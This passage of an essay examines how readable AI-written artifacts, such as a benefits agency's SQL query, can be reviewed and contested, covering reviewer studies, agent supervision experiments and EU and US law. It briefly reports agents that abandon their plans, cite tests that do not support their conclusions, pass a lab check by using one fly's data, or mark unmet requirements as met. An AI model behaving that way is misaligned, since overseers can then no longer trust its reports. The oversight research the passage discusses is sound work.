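for two values *v* and *v*′. A function that never reads *v* always passes. The benefits query has no condition on nationality, so it would pass even if address changes were a close proxy for it. *FairCoder* (2025), another test of bias in code, makes a related objection, that comparing individuals who differ in one attribute can miss differences between groups.

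The two kinds of paired test therefore find different faults. Running one program on matched people exposes a condition that a careful reader could also have found in the code. Sending matched requests to the model can expose a tendency that no single query would reveal, and the auditor doesn't need to know how it arose.

The second kind is harder because the auditor has to run the same version of the model thousands of times with the agency's instruction and database description. An agency or a regulator could arrange this, but a claimant almost certainly couldn't. If the developer updates the model, someone has to repeat the test. An outsider who obtained the agency's past queries could compare districts, but real districts differ in many ways, any of which might explain a gap.

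The result also depends on which pairs the auditor chooses. The two descriptions have to match on everything that could justify a difference. If Eastgate really had more unreported moves, for example, the model might have had a good reason to use the filter more often there. An auditor who varies only the district will learn nothing about age or disability, but testing many attributes can produce false positives. With twenty harmless attributes and the usual 5% threshold, one will appear to matter on average.

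Suppose the auditor gets all of this right, and a claimant in Eastgate learns that the filter put them on the review list. The model would probably have used the filter in about 60 of the 120 Eastgate queries even if they had described Westgate. The test can't show whether the claimant's query is one of those 60 or one of the other 60, so it can't establish whether they were selected because of where they live. The agency still has good reason to change how it uses the model.

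## Whether reviewers find the faults

Premise 6 is that someone can find faults in the artifact and get them corrected. Making the artifact readable doesn't ensure that its faults are found. A fault is visible if a competent reader with enough time could discover it, but it is found only when an actual reviewer notices it. Suppose 80% of the benefits agency's faulty queries have a visible fault, and its reviewers notice half of these. They then catch 40% of the faulty queries. Making every fault visible would raise this to only 50%, while getting reviewers to notice 90% of visible faults would raise it to 72%.

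This problem is older than language-model agents. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. Some could see the weight the model gave each feature of a flat. Seeing the weights of a small model helped people predict its output, but people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because they had too much to look at.

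### Checking model-written queries

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL, the language of the benefits query. Ten of them wrote their own queries. The other ten used a tool based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which turned each question into a query that they could read, edit and run. The tool users finished 31% faster but got only 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the other group. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08). Excluding one person whose tool kept timing out reduces the difference to 14 points.

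One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. The fault was visible in a short query, and all four could read SQL, but the query ran without an error and 39 was a plausible answer.

Most wrong answers came from queries that ran cleanly and returned a plausible result. This was true of 34 of the 65 wrong answers from people with the tool and 26 of the 43 from people who wrote their own queries. Participants' positive remarks as they worked did not reliably predict whether their answers were right.

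Because the tool saved time, both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour (4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without). That speed may make up for the errors when an analyst is exploring data, but not when an agency is choosing people for a fraud review, because a wrong query can affect hundreds of claimants.

A reviewer who knows that a query is faulty should have an easier job. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) told 16 people that each query contained a fault and gave them up to 20 minutes to repair it. The queries were hard even for experts, and half the participants had less than a year's experience. With ChatGPT, they submitted a repair in 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of the repairs were correct. With only a search engine, they submitted five repairs in 16 attempts, and one was correct. Participants typically spent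 5.5 minutes working out what the query and the task meant, and 1.3 minutes verifying a repair.

GPT-5.4, the model most participants were using, repaired the same queries in 90–100% of runs when the researchers asked it to. People working with the model therefore did worse than the model alone. One likely reason is that they often told it too little. Of 60 prompts that contained or referred to a query, 33 included no description of the task or the database. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted a hint, not the solution. This is a sensible way to learn SQL, but an agency that wants to find faults should give the model everything relevant.

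### When the process looks reasonable

An agent's work is harder to check than a single query because there is more of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants could see the agent's plan, a description of every step and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct figure. Another saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

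The researchers then tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text citing its evidence, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

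Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The aquarium task shows why this is weak evidence. The correct process is to look up the prices of a pass and a daily ticket, multiply the ticket price by the number of visits, and subtract. An agent that guesses the youth price follows the same steps, so a flowchart of its run looks almost identical to one of a correct run. A line reading "assumes a youth price" would at least direct the reviewer to the guess.

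For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the agent's full record and compared this display with the original one. They report effect sizes, which are roughly

*g* = (average with the new display − average with the old one) / standard deviation.

| Measure | Old display | New display | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to identify a wrong answer correctly | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
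| Share of all judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1–7) after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display made people faster, barely changed their accuracy and made them more confident when they were wrong. Participants judged 24 wrong answers with each display, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 both times. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old display.

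The intervals are wide, so a larger study could find a real benefit or no effect on speed. The rise in confidence is worrying but has a plausible cause. The researchers prepared the new display by hand from the agent's account, and it showed a green tick next to any requirement that the account wrongly listed as met.

Professional developers also rely on signs that an agent's work is sound. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most rarely watched an agent while it was running. When they reviewed its work afterwards, they used four shortcuts:

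- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd
- trusting the agent in areas they didn't know well

One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". The first two shortcuts look risky because coding agents sometimes abandon their plans or run tests that don't support their conclusions.

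Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. This seems partly right. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The messages contained 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading for an answer of two city names. Some developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One who worked on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But a developer who skims usually has to deal with the resulting bug, whereas in the benefits agency the claimants would suffer most of the harm from a reviewer's shortcut.

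### Right answers from faulty work

Reviewers who focus on the outcome will also miss some faults. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on its routine work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's procedure.

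On the next set of videos, one fly might be nothing like the average.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find faults of this kind. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions, written by three leading models. They used the judgements of physicists and other language models to decide which step in each flawed solution was the first false one. Of the 107 flawed solutions, 83 reached a wrong answer and 24 reached the right one. Eight models then reviewed the solutions, and were sometimes given the correct answer.

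The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a reviewer flags and the share of sound ones that it clears. Seeing the correct answer raised it from 0.637 to 0.796. This looks like much better reviewing, but a rule that reads no reasoning and flags every solution with a wrong final answer would score

(83/107 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.888.

When the models had access to the correct answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, which could be chance. Having the answer helped the models notice that a solution had gone wrong, but there is no sign that it helped them check the reasoning.

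In a further test, Yeadon and colleagues left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the models a false answer presented as correct. When this answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had identified the exact faulty step without seeing an answer, it accepted the solution when given the false answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the models flagged it 58 points more often, mostly blaming a correct step in the middle of the reasoning.

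Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely came with a defective reference answer, so trusting a reference answer is not always reasonable. The result for the 24 solutions is less certain than the others, because the group is small and most of the mistakes in it did not affect the main argument. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it.

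If the benefits agency tells a reviewing model that staff have already approved a query, the model may miss faults it would otherwise have found. The agency could ask for the model's verdict before giving it that information. When Yeadon and colleagues withheld the true answer until the models had given a first verdict, the models located the exact faulty step in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they saw the answer from the start and 26% when they never saw it. People probably need the same precaution. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

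### Stepping in before the damage

Reviewing afterwards is too late for some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account. Many agents therefore show users a plan in advance or ask permission along the way.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent, built on an earlier generation of language model, for six simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. People who could edit the plan and intervene in individual steps were able to repair poor plans and fix errors, which could improve the results. But their involvement didn't bring their trust into line with whether the agent had got the task right. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled them. Being involved also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks it made the plan worse.

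*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected their ability to correct a visible one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users were not correspondingly better at stopping the rest. Whether users intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

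These two studies suggest that plans are more useful for preventing errors than for detecting them. If so, the benefits agency should put more effort into limits that work even when no one notices an error, such as a list of approved columns.

Requests for permission rely on someone noticing faults. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. They also argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills a supervisor needs. Their position paper draws on other people's research, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens with agents.

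A high approval rate would not by itself prove fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two supervisors each approve 970 (97%). One refuses all 20 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones. The other has stopped reading and refuses 30 at random, which on average stops 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 harmful requests. To tell the supervisors apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

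Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid this problem by measuring the effects of interventions. They had small language models do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. They selected 62 runs in which the agent reliably failed and mixed in 25 in which it reliably succeeded. A similar or stronger model supervised each run and was not told how it would end. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run.

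Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to that moment, made the replacement and let the same agent carry on, five times over. The score is

repair = (success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after repeating the original action).

The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes recovers by itself on a second attempt.

On the 62 failing runs, the five supervisors raised the success rate by between 31 and 46 points. Each intervened in at least 59 of the runs, but had more difficulty choosing a moment and a replacement that would change the result. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it saw the whole run afterwards and knew that it had failed, but by only 31 points when it supervised live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. Three other models that did both jobs showed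 no clear difference, so skill at diagnosis gives some indication of skill at prevention, but not a reliable one.

The supervisors also intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that were going to succeed. In ordinary use, a far larger share of runs would presumably succeed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are going to fail. A supervisor that intervenes in all 50, and in 8/25 of the other 950, raises 354 alarms, of which only 14% are justified. At a false-alarm rate of 1/25, more than half would be justified. False alarms did little harm in the simulation because the agent usually finished the task anyway. If a person had to consider each alarm, false alarms could quickly lead to the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The agents in the simulation made honest mistakes, so these figures do not show how well a supervisor would catch an agent that was hiding something.

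### Giving reviewers better odds

Short artifacts help reviewers find faults, and several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split their tasks into small pieces so they could test each one. But the query about authors named Adam was also short, and the people who submitted it still needed a reason to doubt the number 39, such as a short list of authors the query should count and authors it should not.

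Experts often already have such expectations. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs before looking at an agent's analysis of its walk. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong, and the plot shows it in seconds. This check doesn't catch every error. Agents sometimes confused two programming languages, one that numbers video frames from zero and another that starts from one. This attached every label to the wrong frame, but the plots still looked plausible.

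The benefits agency could ask its reviewers to write down what they expect before they see the results. A reviewer might estimate how many claims the query should select and name some cases it should leave out, such as a family the city has moved between temporary flats. This requires knowing how benefits work as well as being able to read SQL, which may take two people.

A better display may help too, though the evidence is mixed. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a 30-person study of SQLucid, a tool that explains each part of a query in plain language and highlights the matching code. Its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools. In another study they describe, three interactive aids gave no significant gain over editing the query directly. The web agent results suggest that the agency should measure how many faults people find, not how confident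 the display makes them.

Adding a second reviewer is less effective than it sounds. If each of two reviewers catches half the faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. But both can easily miss the same fault when the result looks plausible. One developer in the interviews felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers. That check has the same weakness if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

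The agency can measure how well its reviewers find faults by planting some. Suppose it mixes 20 faulty queries into a year's work, and the reviewers catch nine of them (45%) along with six genuine faults. If the genuine faults were equally hard to find, there were probably about 6 / 0.45 ≈ 13, so the reviewers missed about seven. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%, which would put the total number of genuine faults between 9 and 23. This is still much more informative than a record showing that someone approved every query. The planted faults should resemble real ones, such as a column that counts clerical corrections, because reviewers would find a misspelled column name too easily.

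If the agency sends its letters as soon as the query has run, a reviewer who finds a fault the next day can only help to undo the damage. The agency should hold the list until the review is finished and give the reviewer the authority to send the query back. It should also give the reviewer enough time to check each query, because someone with 40 to approve in a morning will probably approve them all.

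## Contesting a decision, and what the law requires

A claimant can sometimes find a fault that the agency's reviewers missed, because claimants know facts about their own lives, such as how often they have moved. Contestability is the power to challenge a decision on its grounds and have it changed, and it requires more than a right to complain. If a claimant writes that a review is unfair without knowing why the agency picked their claim, the agency has nothing specific to reconsider.

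To contest a decision, a person needs four things:

- the grounds for the decision
- the data that the decision-maker applied those grounds to
- a standard that the decision can fail to meet, such as a law or a published policy
- someone who has the power to change the result and will consider the challenge

The benefits query gives the grounds for selecting a claim and shows the claimant which data to check. If the agency holds 60 entries on each claimant and the query shows that only two affect selection, a claimant can check those two and ignore the other 58. But the claimant still has to get a copy of the record from the agency, and also needs a standard and a responsible official, which the query doesn't provide.

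### Objecting to the fact, the rule or the choice of rule

A claimant can accept the agency's criteria but dispute a fact, saying "I moved once" to argue that they don't meet the criteria. They can also dispute the rule itself, saying "moving is not evidence of fraud," or object to how the agency chose that rule over another.

| Objection | What the query provides | What else the claimant needs |
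|---|---|---|
| "I moved once" | The column and the threshold of three | Their record, proof of address, and an official who can correct the entry |
| "Moving is not evidence of fraud" | The exact criterion | The results of past reviews, and a law or policy that requires criteria to work |
| "You chose this rule because of whom it selects" | Only the rule that the agency chose | The instruction, the discarded queries, tests of the model, and a law against discrimination |

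One of the last two objections can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose the agency tried two queries, and each selected 400 claims, 24 of which contained overpayments. The first list included 350 renters and the second included 200, and the agency adopted the first query. A claimant who argues that this query doesn't work will lose, because it finds overpayments twice as often as random selection would. The better objection is that the agency had an equally good query that fell less heavily on renters. A claimant can't make this argument without knowing that the second query existed, and can't learn that from reading the adopted query.

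The objections also call for different remedies. A clerk can take one claim off the list if the claimant proves that they moved only once. But if a claimant proves that moving has nothing to do with fraud, all 400 people have the same grievance, and the clerk probably has no authority to rewrite the query. An agency could therefore have a good procedure for correcting records and still offer no way to contest the rule.

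If staff start their reviews on the day the list arrives, a claimant who wins a challenge six weeks later will already have been through the review.

### Secret scores in Houston

From 2011 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly on a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret from the teachers and the district. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

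The last steps of the calculation were easy to follow. Dividing a teacher's score by its standard error gave an index, and a table converted the index into one of five ratings. An index below −2 meant "well below" expected growth, and an index from −2 up to −1 meant "below". A teacher with a score of −4.2 and a standard error of 2 would have an index of −2.1 and receive the lowest rating, "well below". If a data error had lowered the score by 0.3, the correct index would be −3.9 / 2 = −1.95, and the rating should have been "below". The teacher could check the division and the table but could not check the −4.2. Houston's readable last stage after an opaque model therefore gave teachers almost nothing to contest.

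The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them procedural due process. Procedural due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, such as a job under contract. Under earlier decisions, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to be able to show any error, who the witnesses are, and what they said. The teacher must also get a meaningful hearing before a tribunal that appears impartial and has some academic expertise.

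The district admitted that it had not given teachers enough detail to reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert tried and could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district did not check the scores, and it would not promptly correct a score even when someone found a mistake in it.

The court considered a score "accurate" if the company had applied its own formulas correctly to the right data. It treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, and the district won on that question because the constitution requires only a rational connection between a rule like this and a legitimate aim, which is easy to show. Education Week (2017) reports an objection to how well the scores measured teaching, which was that the method put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving students at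 risk of lower scores. A teacher could still have had this objection after using the full source code to confirm that the company had calculated a score correctly.

The case has limited value as a precedent because the district settled in October 2017, before trial. According to a union press release republished by the education historian Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. In the version published by its national federation, the AFT, the union said it expected this to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

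The benefits query would be much easier to contest than the Houston scores. A claimant who has the query and their record can reproduce the result by counting to three. If the agency stopped someone's benefit because of the query, both documents together would probably give them enough detail to show an error of fact, but the query alone would not. Being selected for a review doesn't itself take away any benefit, however, so an American court might find that a claimant has no right to this information until the agency proposes to cut the benefit.

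### A secret score that a court allowed

A year earlier, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted the use of a score calculated by a secret method. Loomis had pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and trying to flee an officer. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his COMPAS scores, which estimate the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that the use of these scores denied him due process, in part because the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it calculated them.

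The court disagreed, but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, judges may consider the scores as one factor when choosing people for alternatives to prison, judging whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the terms of supervision. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the scores must also come with written warnings about their limitations. The vendor equivant's own account, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, instead presents the ruling as an endorsement and emphasises that the score was not the deciding factor.

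The court also noted that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into his score. That helps a defendant dispute the facts but not the weight the formula gave them, because the weights were secret.

The two cases may be compatible because Houston dismissed people on the basis of the score, while the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence. The judge said the scores only corroborated those reasons and that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. This distinction makes sense in principle, but it relies heavily on decision-makers' accounts of their own thinking. Studies of reviewers suggest that people often accept a plausible result, so a judge may sincerely underestimate how much a score mattered.

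An agency could likewise argue that the query is never determinative, because staff decide every case after it has run. If a court agreed, the agency would have to give claimants much less than the query itself. Under the *Loomis* approach, a number with a warning could be enough.

### When selection counts as a decision in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people more specific rights. Article 22 forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

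Companies used to be able to avoid these rules simply by calculating a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this practice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, and said that its customers made the decisions.

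The court found that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could explain the score but would have had no duty to, and the bank might have had that duty but generally lacked the information.

In the points table discussed earlier, the opaque risk score accounted for 90% of the variation in applicants' totals. If an outside company supplied that score, the lender would be drawing strongly on it, however clearly it published the table, and the company would probably owe applicants an explanation of the score. With the weights swapped, the score would account for only 10%, and the argument would be much weaker. The court didn't say where between these two cases a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that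 the result rested on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. Anyone relying on the ruling may therefore need evidence about how an institution treats thousands of other people.

Whether the benefits query makes a decision in this sense depends on the outcome considered. If staff find fraud in 12 of the 400 claims, 97% of the people on the list don't lose their benefit for fraud. The list is therefore hardly a decision about the benefit, unlike a low score in SCHUFA, which almost always led to refusal. But it does determine that all 400 people get reviewed.

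The dispute would then be about whether a review significantly affects someone. The agency would find it hard to deny this if it suspends payments until the review is over. If staff only compare two files and never contact the claimant, the agency has a good case that the effect isn't significant. Many reviews are somewhere in between, such as one where the agency demands three years of bank statements within two weeks. The SCHUFA ruling supports a broad reading of "decision", but it doesn't settle these cases.

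Even if selection is an automated decision, a legislature can authorise it. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. The court held that such a law must include safeguards, at least the rights to have a person intervene, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. Disclosing the query would not provide any of these rights, but it would make all of them more useful.

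### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled on what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The firm that made the assessment told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting very good credit, so the explanation did not match the decision.

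An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

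The EU court, by contrast, held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person may not be able to understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

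The word "actually" creates a legal distinction close to the one between plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation that CK could easily understand would still fail if it didn't match what the firm had done. The court held that the firm had to explain how it had reached the result that led to the refusal, including why that result differed from the one it had sent her.

The benefits agency could meet most of this standard with two sentences: "We selected your claim because our records show at least three address changes and more than 12 months on benefit. With two address changes, or with 12 months or less, we would not have selected it." Both sentences follow directly from the query, so the agency doesn't need to consult the language model. The raw code might not satisfy the court, because many claimants can't read it. But the court objected to *complex* formulas, and three lines with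 two conditions are not very complex.

It is harder to say whether the agency must also explain why the model chose those conditions. On a narrow reading, the right covers only the procedure by which a system uses someone's personal data. The query would then be the whole procedure, because the language model saw only a description of the database and never used the claimant's data. The court also cited official guidelines that call for "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on", and the "or" suggests that the criteria may be enough.

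The broad reading takes "principles" to include the reasons for the criteria. The court wrote that people must be able to understand the reasons that led to a decision before they contest it, and a claimant who knows only the threshold can't say much about whether it is justified. This reading fits the purpose better, but the narrow one seems closer to the wording. The court didn't decide between them, since nobody in the case suggested that one system had written the rules for another.

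Lawyers also disagree about how much technical detail the ruling requires. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that organisations must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. The judgment itself seems less strict. It accepts simpler explanations and quotes guidelines under which disclosing the full algorithm isn't always necessary. But an organisation that gives only a simple explanation must still be able to show that the explanation is true, and a regulator or court may need the formula to check it.

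Trade secrets do not excuse an organisation from explaining itself. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. A benefits agency is more likely to worry that people will learn to stay just below the threshold, which the ruling does not address. Article 23 of the GDPR allows national laws to restrict access for important public interests if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

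The right to see one's own data is separate and applies whether or not a decision is automated. The court pointed out that people can use it to check whether the data are correct. So a claimant can dispute the number of moves even if the agency shows that staff make every decision, but they might then lose the right to learn that the number of moves was the reason for the decision.

### The AI Act

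The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI systems more directly. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

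The benefits agency's system might not count as high-risk. The agency could argue that choosing claims for review is different from evaluating eligibility. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. A claimant could reply that this exemption never covers systems that profile people, and that profiling includes using someone's data to predict their reliability or movements. The agency might answer that its language model only wrote some code, but that answer would be weaker if the "system" included the database engine as well as the model, because the engine processes people's data.

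If the system is high-risk, four articles matter most here.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked, identify risks and monitor them. A saved query is part of such a record, but it would not show that the agent had tried other thresholds first. Users of these systems generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. If an agency deletes them as soon as the law allows, a claimant who appeals in the seventh month could have nothing to examine.

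Article 13 covers information for "deployers", the organisations that use a system. They must be able to interpret its output and use it properly, and they must receive instructions that cover its accuracy and known limitations. The query is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how often the model's queries are wrong. The article also gives the claimant no direct rights. If the agency had adapted a general-purpose model for this task itself, it might have the provider's legal duties, including writing the instructions.

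Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. A readable query mainly helps with interpretation, and it does not help an official who has no authority to reject the list. The article does not say how to prove that oversight is effective. Under a strict reading, proof would require evidence that reviewers catch faults, such as results from tests with deliberately planted faults, while under a lenient reading, suitable screens, training and a stop button would be enough.

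Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a claimant if an official stopped their benefit after the query picked out their claim.

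The query alone would not satisfy Article 86. It gives the selection criteria, but the agency would also have to explain that a language model wrote them, that a database applied them, and what the official then found. As under the GDPR, it is unclear whether the system's "role" includes its reasons for choosing address changes. It is also unclear when people can start using the right. One could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, or that it has little to apply to until the rules on which systems are high-risk take effect.

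### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before language models. The rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must normally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing "internal standards" or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

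The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

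Suppose a lender automatically refused everyone selected by a query like the agency's. It could comply with the rule by telling them that the reasons were their number of address changes and length of time on record. Showing them the query would go further than the rule requires, because it would also reveal the thresholds. An applicant could use the notice to dispute either fact, but wouldn't learn whether address changes predict missed payments.

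A points table that includes an opaque score is a more difficult case. The commentary accepts several methods for choosing which reasons to disclose. One is to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people average 20 points for payment history and 60 for an opaque "risk score", and a rejected applicant has 18 and 35. The shortfalls are 2 and 25, so the principal reason is the risk score.

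The rule and its commentary favour a strict reading, on which the lender has to find out what produced the opaque score. On a literal reading, the lender could write "risk score" as its reason, because that is a factor in its table. But this would tell the applicant little more than that a score was too low, which is expressly insufficient under the rule. Similarly, under the commentary, a lender that refuses someone because of unpaid debts on a credit report must name the debts, and may not just mention that it used a report. A lender that can't find out what produced the score would have trouble using it lawfully.

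The bureau once addressed this more directly, in a 2022 circular telling lenders that the duty to give specific reasons applies in full when they use complex algorithms, even if the algorithms make the reasons hard to identify. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against choosing reasons from a standard checklist if those reasons did not reflect the real grounds for the decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but the regulation and its commentary remain in effect.

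The withdrawal is weak evidence that the bureau thought this circular was wrong, though a lender might take it as a sign that the bureau no longer holds the strict view. The bureau withdrew 67 documents at once, on subjects as varied as overdrafts and medical debt. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position was that even lawful guidance should go unless it was needed to reduce the burden of compliance. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. The circular no longer shows the bureau's policy, but its reasoning may still persuade a judge because it relied on a rule that hasn't changed.

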